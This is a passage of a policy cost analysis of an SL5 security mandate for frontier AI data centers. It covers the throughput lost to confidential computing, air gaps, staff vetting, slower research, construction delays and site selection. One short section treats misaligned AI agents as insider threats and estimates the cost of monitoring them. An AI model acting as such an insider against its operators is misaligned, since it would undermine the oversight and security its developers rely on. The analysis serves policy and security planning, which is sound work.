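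Two studies from outside the confidential computing business found worse performance than Nvidia's measurements did, but both used a single older H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, Mozilla, 2026) advises operators to start by reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, University of Murcia and IBM, 2025) tested a server that kept swapping models in and out of memory. The server performed badly because every swap sent a whole model through the encrypted route.

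The table gives every result as the share of throughput lost compared with the same hardware in normal mode. Some published figures are larger because they give the gap as a share of the slower run's throughput.

| Source | Hardware | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 system | 1–7.5%, adapted software | not tested |
| Asad and Grunseid | one to eight B200s | under 1% to 3%, adapted software; 34–39%, standard software on one chip | 10–12%; 19% in one low-precision run |
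| Verma and Drean | up to eight B300s or H200s | about 1%, adapted software; 30–48%, ordinary software on eight B300s | 18–21%; 30–32% with LoRA |
| Yin and Wang | one B300 | 13–27%, ordinary software | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | one H100 | 15–17.5% | not tested |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | one H100, swapping models | 31–41% | not tested |

### Converting lost throughput into dollars

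A campus that loses 5 percent of its throughput does as much work as one 5 percent smaller. For the $40 billion model facility, that loss is equivalent to wasting $2 billion of capital.

| Throughput lost | Equivalent capital | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.4 billion | $85 million |
| 5% | $2.0 billion | $425 million |
| 15% | $6.0 billion | $1.3 billion |

Restoring the lost output would cost slightly more, because the additional chips would run in confidential mode too. The operator would need to add $2.1 billion of capacity after a 5 percent loss and $7.1 billion after a 15 percent loss.

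The middle estimate for a fully shielded campus was $290 million a year. Encryption costs the same if it reduces throughput by 3.4 percent, and more than four times as much if it reduces throughput by 15 percent.

For a campus that only runs trained models on well-adapted software, 5 percent is a reasonable and perhaps cautious estimate of the lost capacity. For a campus that trains models, 15 percent is a better guess, since it falls between the 10 to 12 percent that Asad and Grunseid measured in most of their training runs and the 18 to 21 percent that Verma and Drean measured for full fine-tuning. A campus that split its capacity evenly between the two, losing 4 percent on inference and 15 percent on training, would lose 9.5 percent overall, or about $3.8 billion in capital terms.

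Some of that loss would occur without the mandate, because some operators would turn on confidential mode anyway, for example to reassure business customers. In a survey by IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, 18 percent of organizations already used the technology in production and 57 percent were piloting it, according to VentureBeat. The survey did not cover frontier AI companies separately, and using the technology for some customer data is a much smaller step than using it for every chip on a campus.

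### Costs that the benchmarks leave out

These tests used at most one server with eight chips, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands of servers that constantly exchange results. Chips normally send data straight to the network, but Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode on Blackwell blocks this, so the data must go through the host. On the B300, Yin and Wang found that a single transfer process on that route got only about 20 percent of normal bandwidth, and many in parallel got 60 to 70 percent. The loss in large-scale training could therefore be well above 15 percent, but no published measurement shows how large it is.

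TDISP, a new hardware standard, would let accelerators and network cards reach protected memory directly. Asad and Grunseid expect it to remove the detour, but it was not yet available on the system they tested. Without it, faster chips could increase the performance loss. Yin and Wang found that the same workload lost about 10 percent of its performance on one Blackwell chip and about 26 percent on the much faster B300, because computation sped up while transfers into and out of protected memory did not. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has 2.5 times as much computing power per chip for inference but only twice the bandwidth between chips.

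The benchmarks also measure the slowdown from weaker protection than the SL5 draft requires. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to block the host from its memory and to check that all code is authorized. On Blackwell, both functions depend on security features in the host's processor. Nvidia's security model excludes physical attacks on the chip, and current chips don't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data. An operator that turned on confidential mode today would therefore incur the slowdown without meeting the draft's requirements.

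Adding the missing features need not make chips much bigger or slower. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) describes an AI chip with built-in protection against an untrusted host. The security parts took up less than 1 percent of the chip, and training a small image model took 3 percent longer. That workload is much smaller than frontier training.

Development time is a bigger obstacle than chip area, because designers have to include these features before they finalize a chip, and the work takes years. If chipmakers raised prices by an illustrative 2 percent to cover their development costs, the model facility would pay about $540 million more for its $27 billion of computing equipment.

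The operator would also need to adapt its own software. Yin and Wang cut the time to load one large model into a confidential chip from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds, but had to redesign the loading process to do it. If 200 engineers, at $500,000 a year each, spent two years on such changes, the one-time cost would be $200 million, and a company with several campuses could reuse most of the work.

The air gap adds recurring costs because staff could no longer use cloud services, online code libraries or outside AI tools from the protected network. The company would have to run its own copies and bring in updates through the staging area. Hiring a hundred more people to maintain these replacements would cost $50 million a year at the same salary, as much as losing 0.6 percent of throughput. Restricted access would also slow research, which would add to the cost.

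The air gap also prevents the campus from serving the public. Thiergart and colleagues had in mind a lab close to automating AI research, which gets more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The restriction would be far more expensive for a company that depends on paying customers. If half of the model facility had been serving customers, the air gap would end that use of capacity that costs about $4.25 billion a year to own and run, ten times the yearly cost of a 5 percent encryption loss.

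The company would not lose all of that, since it could use the space for training and serve customers from another site. But if it served the same model from a less protected site, thieves could steal the weights there. A mandate would have to specify whether every copy of a protected model must stay behind the air gap, and that decision could affect the cost more than all the network equipment.

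### RAND's secure inference data center

A site that only runs finished models is easier to secure than one that also trains them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for such a site at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which physically let data pass in only one direction. The most sensitive components have few features so that engineers can prove mathematically that they behave as intended.

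RAND's researchers believe that companies could build such a site now with proven technology. RAND had concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible, though the new judgment covers a much narrower kind of facility. That judgment is about a design, and the researchers urge interested organizations to begin detailed design and prototyping. The cost and speed of a working site therefore remain uncertain.

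In return, the site would have limited connectivity, fixed software and tight limits on physical access. The paper acknowledges that these restrictions make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

Freezing software could be expensive in a field where updates bring large gains. An operator that froze its software before adapting it to confidential mode might be stuck with a 30 percent performance loss that competitors had reduced to a few percent. Changing the software later would mean repeating at least some of the checks that established trust in the site.

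Underuse could cost even more. Suppose an operator set aside 50 megawatts of the model facility for a secure inference site, about as much as the small shielded enclave could hold. That share of the campus costs about $425 million a year to own and run. If restricted access left half of it idle, the operator would waste more than $210 million a year, compared with about $15 million a year for the enclave's shielded construction.

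## Estimating the cost of guards, vetting and slower work

A mandate would add guards, investigators and auditors to an operator's payroll and slow down its existing staff. The cost of the added staff is fairly easy to estimate from wage data and government price lists. The cost of slower work may well be larger, but nobody seems to have measured it.

Both estimates use an illustrative workforce. The $40 billion model facility has 1,000 workers on site, including 100 guards and 400 technicians who maintain the computer halls. Another 2,000 researchers and engineers, who cost $500,000 a year each, use its machines from offices elsewhere. A developer with several campuses should count these 2,000 people only once, because the campuses would share them.

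### Guards

A post staffed around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year. A full-time guard works about 1,800 hours after leave and training, so each post needs about five people. American security guards earn a median of $38,020 a year, and the best-paid tenth earn at least $58,840, according to federal data for 2025 in O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*.

Alarm rules help determine how many guard posts a campus needs. Under the SCIF standards that Thiergart and colleagues adopt, guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secret material is in approved locked containers, and within 5 minutes if it is not. Weights loaded on running machines look more like material outside a container, so a large campus would need its own response teams, because local police could rarely arrive in time.

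Suppose the operator would have staffed 20 posts anyway, with five guards per post who cost $60,000 each including benefits. That comes to $6 million a year. If the mandate raised this to 60 posts, with armed and better-trained guards at $100,000 each, the cost would be $30 million a year. The extra $24 million is about 0.3 percent of the $8.5 billion a year it costs to own and run the site.

### The five staff tiers in the SL5 draft

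Thiergart and colleagues assign every job a sensitivity level, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems. People at every level fill out a private version of the SF-86, the US government's long questionnaire for security clearance applicants.

| Tier | Checks | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Questionnaire, periodic criminal-record checks, account audits | Standard nondisclosure agreement, acknowledgment of monitoring |
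| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel, accepting two-person approval of critical operations |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, intensive monitoring | Special rules for custodians of weights, restrictions after leaving the job |

The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. By comparison, someone with a federal clearance might have gone five years between investigations before agencies switched to continuous automated checks.

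The top vetting tier, SenL-5, could cover many more people than intended. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as the tier for custodians of the weights, but only its holders may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and every workstation on the protected network has to be in a Red Zone. Read literally, these rules mean that each technician who replaces a part and each researcher who logs in needs either SenL-5 vetting or an escort. A regulator would have to relax the rule for offices or accept that thousands of people need the most demanding vetting.

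The researchers' offices would also have to meet the SCIF building rules. At 150 square feet per person, 2,000 researchers need 300,000 square feet. The $1,315 premium per square foot for shielded space would add about $390 million, or $50 million a year over the life of the offices. The earlier building estimates covered only the campus, so they don't include this cost.

### The price of vetting and the wait

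From October 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs most US background investigations, charges agencies $5,890 for a Top Secret clearance investigation (DCSA, 2025). For Pentagon cases it charges $6,240, which includes deciding whether to grant the clearance. A Secret clearance investigation costs $455. Continuous vetting, which automatically checks records for new problems, costs $83 to $95 per person each year.

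An AI company cannot order from this list, because agencies request and pay for the investigations, but the prices are a useful benchmark for private vetting of similar depth. The model facility would have about 3,500 people to vet, counting the extra staff described below. Buying each of them the $5,890 investigation every 13 months would cost about $19 million a year. This estimate is probably too high, since the lower tiers need fewer checks and DCSA charges only $3,230 to repeat a Top Secret investigation.

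A private company cannot get the government's level of assurance about its staff, however much it spends. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and think companies may need government help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. They also leave open how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard and how much monitoring California and Illinois law would allow.

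Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that requiring government clearances for everyone would be unworkable because so many non-citizens are critical to American AI companies. If a mandate excluded them, a lab could lose some of its best researchers, a loss that price lists don't include.

Clearances are also slow. ClearanceJobs, a recruiting site for people who hold them, reports that a contractor's employee now waits an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance. The investigation takes 97 of those days and the decision that follows takes 126. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, reports in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) that the investigation phase fell from 157 days to 60. That figure leaves out the slowest tenth of cases and covers more than contractors, so it does not necessarily conflict with ClearanceJobs'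 97 days. All such numbers deserve caution, because the Government Accountability Office found 86 percent of the official timeliness statistics it analyzed to be inaccurate, according to Jones in *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*.

For an employer, the main cost of vetting is the job left unfilled during the wait, as Jones points out. If the lab replaced 15 percent of its researchers each year, and all 300 new hires waited 243 days on full pay, the wait would cost about $100 million a year. The real cost should be much lower. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people undergoing federal vetting can start work before the final decision, though the estimate includes less sensitive jobs and relies on incomplete data from agencies. If the same share held at the lab, the cost would fall to $20 million. New hires could also work on unprotected projects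 while they waited.

### Higher pay and two-person rules

People with clearances earn more, but it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the clearance. IBM's *Working in the security clearance world* puts the premium for Top Secret jobs at 15 to 25 percent over similar jobs without a clearance, but names no source for the figure. The survey in ClearanceJobs' *From Secret to TS/SCI to Full Scope Poly* (2026) found average total pay of $139,261 for people cleared for the most sensitive intelligence and $107,439 for those with a Secret clearance. The first group earned 30 percent more, but the two groups do different jobs and may differ in experience.

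At 20 percent, the premium would cost about $22 million a year for the 900 site staff who are not guards, if they earn $120,000 on average. For the 2,000 researchers it would cost $200 million, more than the guards, investigations and audits combined.

Researchers might need a premium of much less than 20 percent. IBM attributes the premium partly to the small pool of people who already have clearances. A company that did its own vetting could hire anyone who passed, so that scarcity would mostly disappear. It would still have to compensate people for reporting their travel and foreign contacts and for accepting limits on their next job. If the mandate covered every American lab, researchers would also have fewer places to work without those rules. The premium for researchers could therefore total anywhere from almost nothing to $200 million.

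Thiergart and colleagues want two authorized people present in a Red Zone at all times, and two people to approve any operation on the weights. The cost of the presence rule depends on how strictly it is read. If it only means that nobody may be alone in a hall, it costs very little, because a large hall usually has several people in it. If it means that a second person must watch each task, every technician who now works alone needs a partner. Suppose that half of the 400 technicians normally work alone. The strict reading would then require 200 more, plus perhaps 50 escorts for outside repair crews. At $150,000 each in pay and overhead, these 250 people would cost about $38 million a year.

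### Security staff and outside inspection

These measures need staff to run them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that AI companies employ dedicated security officers who know how to vet people and comply with clearance rules. Thiergart and colleagues also want an insider-threat program that brings together security, legal and personnel staff. Hiring 100 more specialists at $250,000 each would cost $25 million a year.

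Outside inspectors would check that the company does what it promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit for AI developers, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out serious deception. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible, so any price for those would be a guess. The audits also cover misuse, harmful model behavior and effects on society, so only part of their price would count as a cost of the security mandate. This estimate uses an illustrative $5 million a year for that part.

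Paper audits would not show whether a site can withstand a real attack. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and manipulation of staff. There is no public price for such an exercise. At an illustrative $5 million each, four would cost $20 million a year. The government might pay, since its own agencies would do the work.

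The table adds up the staff costs for the model facility. Only the investigation prices and the wage data behind the guard estimate are official. The headcounts and the budgets for audits and attack exercises are illustrative.

| Item | Added cost per year |
|---|---|
| Guards | $24 million |
| Second technicians and escorts | $38 million |
| Security specialists | $25 million |
| Background investigations | $19 million |
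| Audits and attack exercises | $25 million |
| Higher pay for site staff | $22 million |
| Secure offices for researchers | $50 million |
| **Total** | **about $200 million** |
| Higher pay for researchers, if they need 20 percent more | up to $200 million |

The total is 2.4 percent of the site's yearly cost, or 4.7 percent with the full pay premium for researchers. For comparison, the middle estimate for the building was $290 million a year, and a 5 percent loss of computing capacity to encryption would cost $425 million.

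### How security slows research

Approvals are the simplest cause of delay. Because Weight Enclaves run only tested, signed code, researchers are not allowed to write and run code there interactively, as they usually would. If an experiment normally takes two days and approval adds half a day, a researcher completes 20 percent fewer experiments. The same half day lengthens a month-long training run by less than 2 percent. Approval slows short, exploratory experiments the most, although researchers can recover some of the time by preparing the next experiment while they wait.

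Limiting access to the newest model means fewer people can find its faults or build on it. This is a particular problem for safety research, much of which involves testing the strongest model available.

The cap on outgoing data makes it hard to take results elsewhere. Staff who study a model's internal calculations produce large files, and any data above the cap has to leave on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training one model across several sites may be infeasible under this rule.

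Compartments keep teams from seeing each other's work. A spy who joins one team can't expose the work of the others, but useful ideas don't spread either, and two teams may spend months on the same dead end.

Thiergart and colleagues try to limit these costs by applying the strictest rules only in the enclaves. On the rest of the protected network, researchers can test prototypes that have not passed the full human review. How much the rules slow a lab would depend largely on how much of its work it can do outside the enclaves.

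### What people have estimated

AI Lab Watch, a newsletter that follows the safety practices of AI companies, argues that SL5 would be very costly, mainly because it would slow development. The author gives no percentage and says in a footnote that the view is based on impressions from talking with security people. Security people know which controls staff complain about, but they don't usually track how much research gets done.

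Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is more optimistic. He agrees that the main cost of security is lost speed, and says a measure would be untenable if it slowed a company by, for example, 50 percent. He thinks most measures have a much smaller effect, though adopting all of them at once would be quite disruptive.

His main argument is that almost nobody needs direct access to the weights. Researchers can send a model questions and adjust it through a controlled interface, much as customers do. A cap on outgoing data, like the one in the SL5 draft, could then stop the weights from leaving while letting ordinary answers through. He compares the weights to the master keys behind secure websites, which companies guard closely while billions of people rely on them. He also expects costs to fall if governments pay for research and companies share what they learn.

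Brundage is optimistic about a narrower goal than the SL5 draft's. He suspects that protecting most research ideas would cost too much, because a person can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. Thiergart and colleagues count research and software among the assets to protect. Compartments between teams mainly protect ideas, so a mandate limited to weights might not need most of those compartments. Some of the disagreement about cost therefore comes from disagreement about what to protect.

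The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the task force's goal as reaching SL5 "while also maintaining productivity", and says this would take unprecedented coordination across the industry. Nevo argues that developing the tools for SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress. That may be right, but a mandate would require companies to use the tools, and Nevo accepts that there is a trade-off between speed and security.

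No AI company or classified laboratory seems to have published a measurement of how much its security rules slow research. Data on clearance waits cover the time before people start, not how fast they work afterwards. Few classified laboratories have an unclassified counterpart doing the same work, so a fair comparison would be difficult even with full access to their records. AI companies could measure the slowdown more easily by logging how long experiments wait for approval and comparing the same team's output before and after a new rule. A regulator could ask for those records while phasing in a mandate.

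### Putting a price on slower research

AI Lab Watch guesses in a footnote that AI systems that made a lab's employees ten times faster would speed up its progress only about threefold, because computing power matters more than labor. If progress is proportional to labor raised to a fixed power, that power is about 0.48, since 10 to the power of 0.48 is roughly 3. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much progress slows when employees work more slowly.

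The model facility costs $8.5 billion a year and its researchers another $1 billion, so the lab spends $9.5 billion a year on progress if the whole campus does research. The last column is that sum multiplied by the share of progress lost.

| Researchers work slower by | Progress falls by | Equivalent cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | $0.5 billion |
| 25% | 13% | $1.2 billion |
| 50% | 28% | $2.7 billion |

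With these numbers, a slowdown of about 9 percent would cost as much as everything in the staff table, including the full pay premium for researchers. If half the campus served customers, each figure in the last column would fall by a little under half.

The formula rests on one person's guess about the effect of speeding people up, so it could understate the harm from slowing them down. If chips sat idle while researchers waited for approval, progress might slow almost as much as the researchers did, and a 10 percent slowdown would cost nearly $1 billion a year. The figures also leave out the harm from falling behind rivals that do not follow the same rules.

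### When AI agents do the research

AI agents would remove some of the costs above. An agent that runs on the protected network does not need a secure office, a clearance or a higher salary. Agents could also take over part of the security work, such as reviewing code before someone signs it.

Approvals could cost far more when agents run the experiments, because agents work much faster than people. An agent that finishes an experiment in two hours and then waits twelve for a person to approve the next one would complete 86 percent fewer experiments than one that never waits. The SL5 draft avoids much of this delay by letting agents run experiments in confined environments outside the enclaves without full human review. A mandate that required a person to approve each experiment would eliminate most of the benefit of using agents.

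AI agents can also be insider threats. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* argues that a model with harmful goals poses the same insider risk as a disloyal employee, and recommends that the US government evaluate and monitor its AI models. Thiergart and colleagues recognize the threat, but their first draft contains no measures specific to it. Monitoring agents takes computing power rather than guards. If it used 2 percent of the model facility's capacity, it would cost $170 million a year, about seven times as much as the extra guards.

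## Estimating the delay to construction

A mandate could also delay a campus's opening. The length of the delay depends on what else the builders are waiting for, so an estimate has to start with how long these sites take to build without a mandate.

### How long a large campus takes

Among the sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of total power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. The one-year figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2, its Tennessee campus. A year later, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described the largest sites as going from empty land to operation in under two years. OpenAI's Abilene campus was on a schedule of about two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Two years is a fair default for the model facility, the illustrative $40 billion campus.

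Construction has sped up. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) used satellite images to follow 138 American projects due in 2025 and found that the median build took about five months less than older planning models assume. SynMax partly credits standardized modular designs. In the fastest project, Meta installed chips in climate-controlled fabric tents before the permanent walls had cured.

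Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that SynMax's images suggest 40 percent of sites due in 2026 could be late, some by more than three months. Researchers at the Oxford Smith School and the financial firm Marex found that up to half of planned AI data centers were behind schedule. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) dispute a similar claim about American capacity in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*.

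These findings can all be roughly right, because a project can be built faster than earlier ones and still miss its announced date. By SynMax's count, nearly 600 projects were once scheduled to open in 2026, and only about 200 are likely to. An estimate of a mandate's effect based on announced dates would therefore include delays that would have happened without the mandate.

### What sets the pace

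Power equipment is often the slowest item. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026) cites a Wood Mackenzie survey in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks, about 30 months, to arrive, and the largest units took 144 weeks. Developers who signed power and equipment contracts early are opening sites quickly, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026) also lists local opposition and shortages of skilled labor as obstacles. A site on federal land might avoid some of the permitting delays.

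Work on power, buildings and chips proceeds in parallel, and the campus opens when the slowest chain of tasks, called the critical path, is finished. A security step delays the opening only if it lengthens the critical path or makes another chain longer than the critical path.

Suppose the model facility's buildings would be ready in month 24 without a mandate. The table shows the opening month for a developer who ordered transformers late and for one who ordered them early.

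| Security work added to the buildings | Power ready in month 30 | Power ready in month 18 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Opens in month 30 | Opens in month 24 |
| 4 months | Month 30, no delay | Month 28, 4 months late |
| 9 months | Month 33, 3 months late | Month 33, 9 months late |

The same rule would therefore do the most harm to the developers who planned best, while adding no delay at a site that already had to wait half a year for a transformer.

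### Steps a mandate could add

**Design approval and accreditation.** An official normally has to approve the security plan for a SCIF and later accredit the finished room before secret work starts. The government does not seem to publish how long either step takes. H.R. 6326, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress, would require a plan for running security review, construction and computer installation in parallel, which suggests they often run one after another now. The bill also raises the question of whether standard design templates could shorten the review. Templates would suit AI companies, which already reuse modular designs. The defense act that Congress passed (U.S. Congress, 2025) also calls for a plan for one accreditation system across the intelligence agencies.

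Thiergart and colleagues allow operators to certify themselves, which would avoid the wait for government accreditation. If a mandate required government accreditation, an operator could limit the delay by opening one hall at a time or by running work that doesn't need the protection while it waited.

Requiring every construction worker to hold a security clearance before starting would delay a project by six to eight months if vetting began at groundbreaking. A first Secret clearance for a contractor's employee takes an average of 197 days, according to ClearanceJobs, and a Top Secret clearance takes 243. The Abilene campus had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025, and Epoch AI notes that it is hard to vet that many people from many different companies.

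Few projects would need to vet every construction worker. The government mostly has security teams watch the builders instead. A mandate could reserve vetting for the few hundred people who finish the shielded halls, and their checks could run while other crews clear land and pour concrete. The Performance Accountability Council reports that preliminary decisions for high-risk federal jobs, which let people start before the full investigation ends, take about three and a half weeks. Labor shortages are a harder problem. If electricians are already scarce, excluding some of them would slow the whole site, even if the checks started earlier.

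**Supervised materials and hardware inspection.** Thiergart and colleagues want counterfeit checks, physical inspection and tamper detection for components. Epoch AI assumes about 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If the model facility's 8,000 racks were installed over those 150 days, inspectors would have to clear 53 a day. At 40 a day, inspection would take 200 days and add seven weeks. Checking racks at the factory, before the building is ready, would remove most of that delay.

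**Replacing Chinese equipment** could be the slowest step. IAPS warns that attackers can tamper with power and cooling systems before installation, and recommends moving supply chains for key components out of China. A developer who had to cancel a Chinese transformer and reorder elsewhere could go to the back of a 128-week queue. A rule that exempted existing orders, or allowed them after inspection, would avoid the longest delays but provide somewhat less security.

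A mandate would also rule out some fast methods. Fabric tents like Meta's, for example, could not meet SCIF standards.

### Designing security in or adding it later

Thiergart and colleagues warn that labs cannot retrofit long-lead items, mainly buildings and chips, on short notice. A campus that broke ground in early 2027 and took two years to build would open within their 2028 to 2029 target for SL5 readiness. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* similarly concludes that OpenAI's planned sites have time to finish by 2029. Developers are therefore deciding now whether the data halls at these sites will have shielding by the deadline.

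The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force behind the draft, says it wants labs to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. If vetting took as long as a Top Secret clearance, it would not fit into that time, so a lab would have to vet its staff before deciding.

Paying for shielding early lets an operator reach SL5 quickly without having to follow its rules in the meantime. For the model facility, this costs $2.2 billion, the middle estimate for fully shielded halls. The operator could put off the air gap, the slower encrypted computing and the extra staff until it needed them.

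Retrofitting the halls later, with six months of closure, would cost about $6.4 billion. On cost alone, building early is worthwhile if the chance of needing the shielding is above about 34 percent (the $2.2 billion cost of building early divided by $6.4 billion). If the need arises two years later, discounting at 10 percent raises the threshold to 42 percent. An operator that could wait until it next replaced its chips would avoid most of the closure, so the case for paying early depends on the need arising suddenly.

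The threshold covers only the operator's own costs. It leaves out the harm from a theft during the months of retrofitting, some of which would fall on other people. Including that harm would justify building early at a lower probability.

Early builders also risk building to the wrong standard. Thiergart and colleagues expect to revise their draft significantly, and government rules change too. In May 2026 the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew a planning requirement that many contractors had used to schedule SCIF upgrades around 2028, according to the property firm Cushman & Wakefield. Companies still needed to meet tougher standards but no longer had that date to plan around.

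### What a month of delay costs

If the finished campus sits idle, the capital cost on the $40 billion spent on it is $4 billion a year at a 10 percent annual rate, or about $330 million a month.

That figure is too high if the chips have not arrived. About $27 billion of the total is computing equipment, which is usually delivered near the end of construction. An operator who learns of a delay early enough can postpone those deliveries, so only the other $13 billion sits unused, at a cost of about $110 million a month.

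This estimate is too low if the chips are already installed, because chips lose value as newer ones come out, even while switched off. At Epoch AI's recovery factor of 24 percent a year, the servers cost $540 million a month to own. About $225 million of that is financing, and the remaining $315 million is lost value. The same method gives about $30 million a month of lost value for everything other than the servers.

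| What sits idle for a month | Financing | Lost value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power plant only | $110 million | $30 million | about $140 million |
| Whole campus, chips installed | $330 million | $350 million | about $680 million |

Adding a month's lost revenue to the $680 million would count the same money twice, because customers' payments cover financing and depreciation. The correct method is to take the revenue the campus would have earned, subtract the running costs it saved, and use the result in place of the $680 million.

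Recent contracts put that revenue far above the cost of ownership. In 2026 SpaceX, which now owns Colossus, agreed to rent about 325,000 Nvidia chips to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month and about 110,000 to Google for $920 million a month (Fortune, 2026), or roughly $3,800 and $8,400 per chip per month. At the lower rate, the model facility would bring in about $2.2 billion a month if its 8,000 racks held 72 chips each. Staying shut would save perhaps $50 million a month in electricity.

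That is probably an upper bound. The contracts may cover different chips and services, and the prices reflect a shortage that may not last. The country also loses less than the operator when customers can rent elsewhere, though it would lose nearly as much if a mandate delayed every new campus at once.

An operator can also lose a whole contract because of delay. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026; the title is in Singapore dollars) reports that Google could cancel the deal, worth about US$30 billion through mid-2029, if SpaceX did not deliver access to the chips by September 30, with a one-month grace period. Under terms like these, a delay that outlasts the grace period could cost the operator far more than a shorter one.

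The table gives three illustrative cases for the model facility, using the cost of ownership and leaving out lost profit.

| Case | What happens | One-time cost |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Security work fits inside the wait for power | none |
| Middle | Opening slips three months and chip deliveries move with it | about $0.4 billion |
| High | Chips sit installed for six months awaiting accreditation | about $4.1 billion |

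A month of delay costs nearly five times as much in the high case as in the middle case because the operator has less warning. A regulator could therefore reduce the cost without weakening the standard by inspecting the walls and shielding before the chips arrive and leaving only short checks for the end.

### Speed and national advantage

Opponents of strict security worry that it would give rivals who do not follow the same rules the lead in AI. The worry is serious because the industry is growing quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a mandate that delayed every new American campus by three months would leave the largest one at any given date with about 74 percent of the capacity it would otherwise have had. A six-month delay would leave it with about 55 percent.

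The American lead in computing is large, however. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. At one doubling every seven months, that gap equals about 27 months of growth, and a single three-month delay would reduce it by a ninth. This compares only two sites, and China has other data centers. A lead in computing also does not guarantee an equal lead in models.

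Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues the opposite in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He claims that insecure labs are building models for China, and that it is better to move at 90 percent speed and keep a lead than to move at full speed and have everything stolen. He calls the problem a tragedy of the commons, because a single lab that slowed by 10 percent would fall behind its competitors, while every lab would gain if all of them slowed a little. He also expects the government to demand strict security eventually, and thinks that imposing it suddenly would slow research far more than phasing it in.

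His estimates allow a rough comparison of delay with theft. He thinks that stealing American research secrets would be worth as much to China as a computing cluster at least ten times larger. At the current pace of growth, a tenfold increase takes about 23 months. In terms of lead time alone, a mandate that caused a three-month delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the chance of such a theft by about 13 percentage points.

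Both sides can dispute that number. The tenfold estimate is one person's judgment from 2024, and it concerns ideas, which walls and shielding protect less well than they protect weights. On the other side, Aschenbrenner argues that a longer lead leaves time to make powerful systems safe, a benefit that is left out when the comparison is made in months of computing growth.

The more damaging objection comes from his own essay, which quotes an unnamed security expert's estimate that even after a crash program by private companies, China could probably still steal the weights if it made that its top priority. If that is right, a mandate that relied on companies alone might cause the three-month delay and leave the chance of theft nearly as high as before. Whether the delay is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how much the government helps, especially with vetting staff and testing defenses.

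## Choosing sites under the mandate

Developers of AI campuses look for electricity first. *How to find the ‘sweet spots’ to build all those data centers* (2025), a guide from the consulting firm ICF, gives energy the most weight among four groups of factors. The American Public Power Association lists the other three as fiber-optic connections, environmental requirements, and regulation and policy. A high-security mandate would add requirements to that list and rule out some sites that look attractive today.

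### What decides location today

According to Latitude Media's *How to find the sweet spot for siting a data center*, developers used to find land first, then seek environmental and community approval, and request a grid connection last, expecting it to take less than two years. By the late 2000s, connection queues had grown so long that many of their projects failed.

How soon a site can get power matters more than the price of that power. IFP, a think tank, estimated in its 2025 series *Compute in America* that the electricity for an AI chip costs only about 5 percent as much as the chip and its share of the building. Energy accounts for about $0.6 billion of the $40 billion model facility's $8.5 billion yearly cost. Halving the price of power would save $0.3 billion a year, while opening three months late with the chips installed would cost about $2 billion.

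Taxes can matter more than power prices. Many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax, and at an illustrative 6 percent rate the exemption would save the model facility $1.6 billion on its computing equipment. But Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that some governors are turning to new taxes on data centers' energy use, some counties already have moratoriums on construction, and statewide moratoriums are advancing in some legislatures.

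Facilities that answer users in real time work better close to those users, as Brookings explains, while facilities that train models can be almost anywhere with enough power. A mandate for campuses that train frontier models would therefore apply to the facilities that can relocate most easily.

### What security would add

Thiergart and colleagues want layers of protection, such as fences and controlled ground, around each Red Zone, and want developers to consider those layers when choosing a site. They set no distances. If a regulator set them, developers would need more land.

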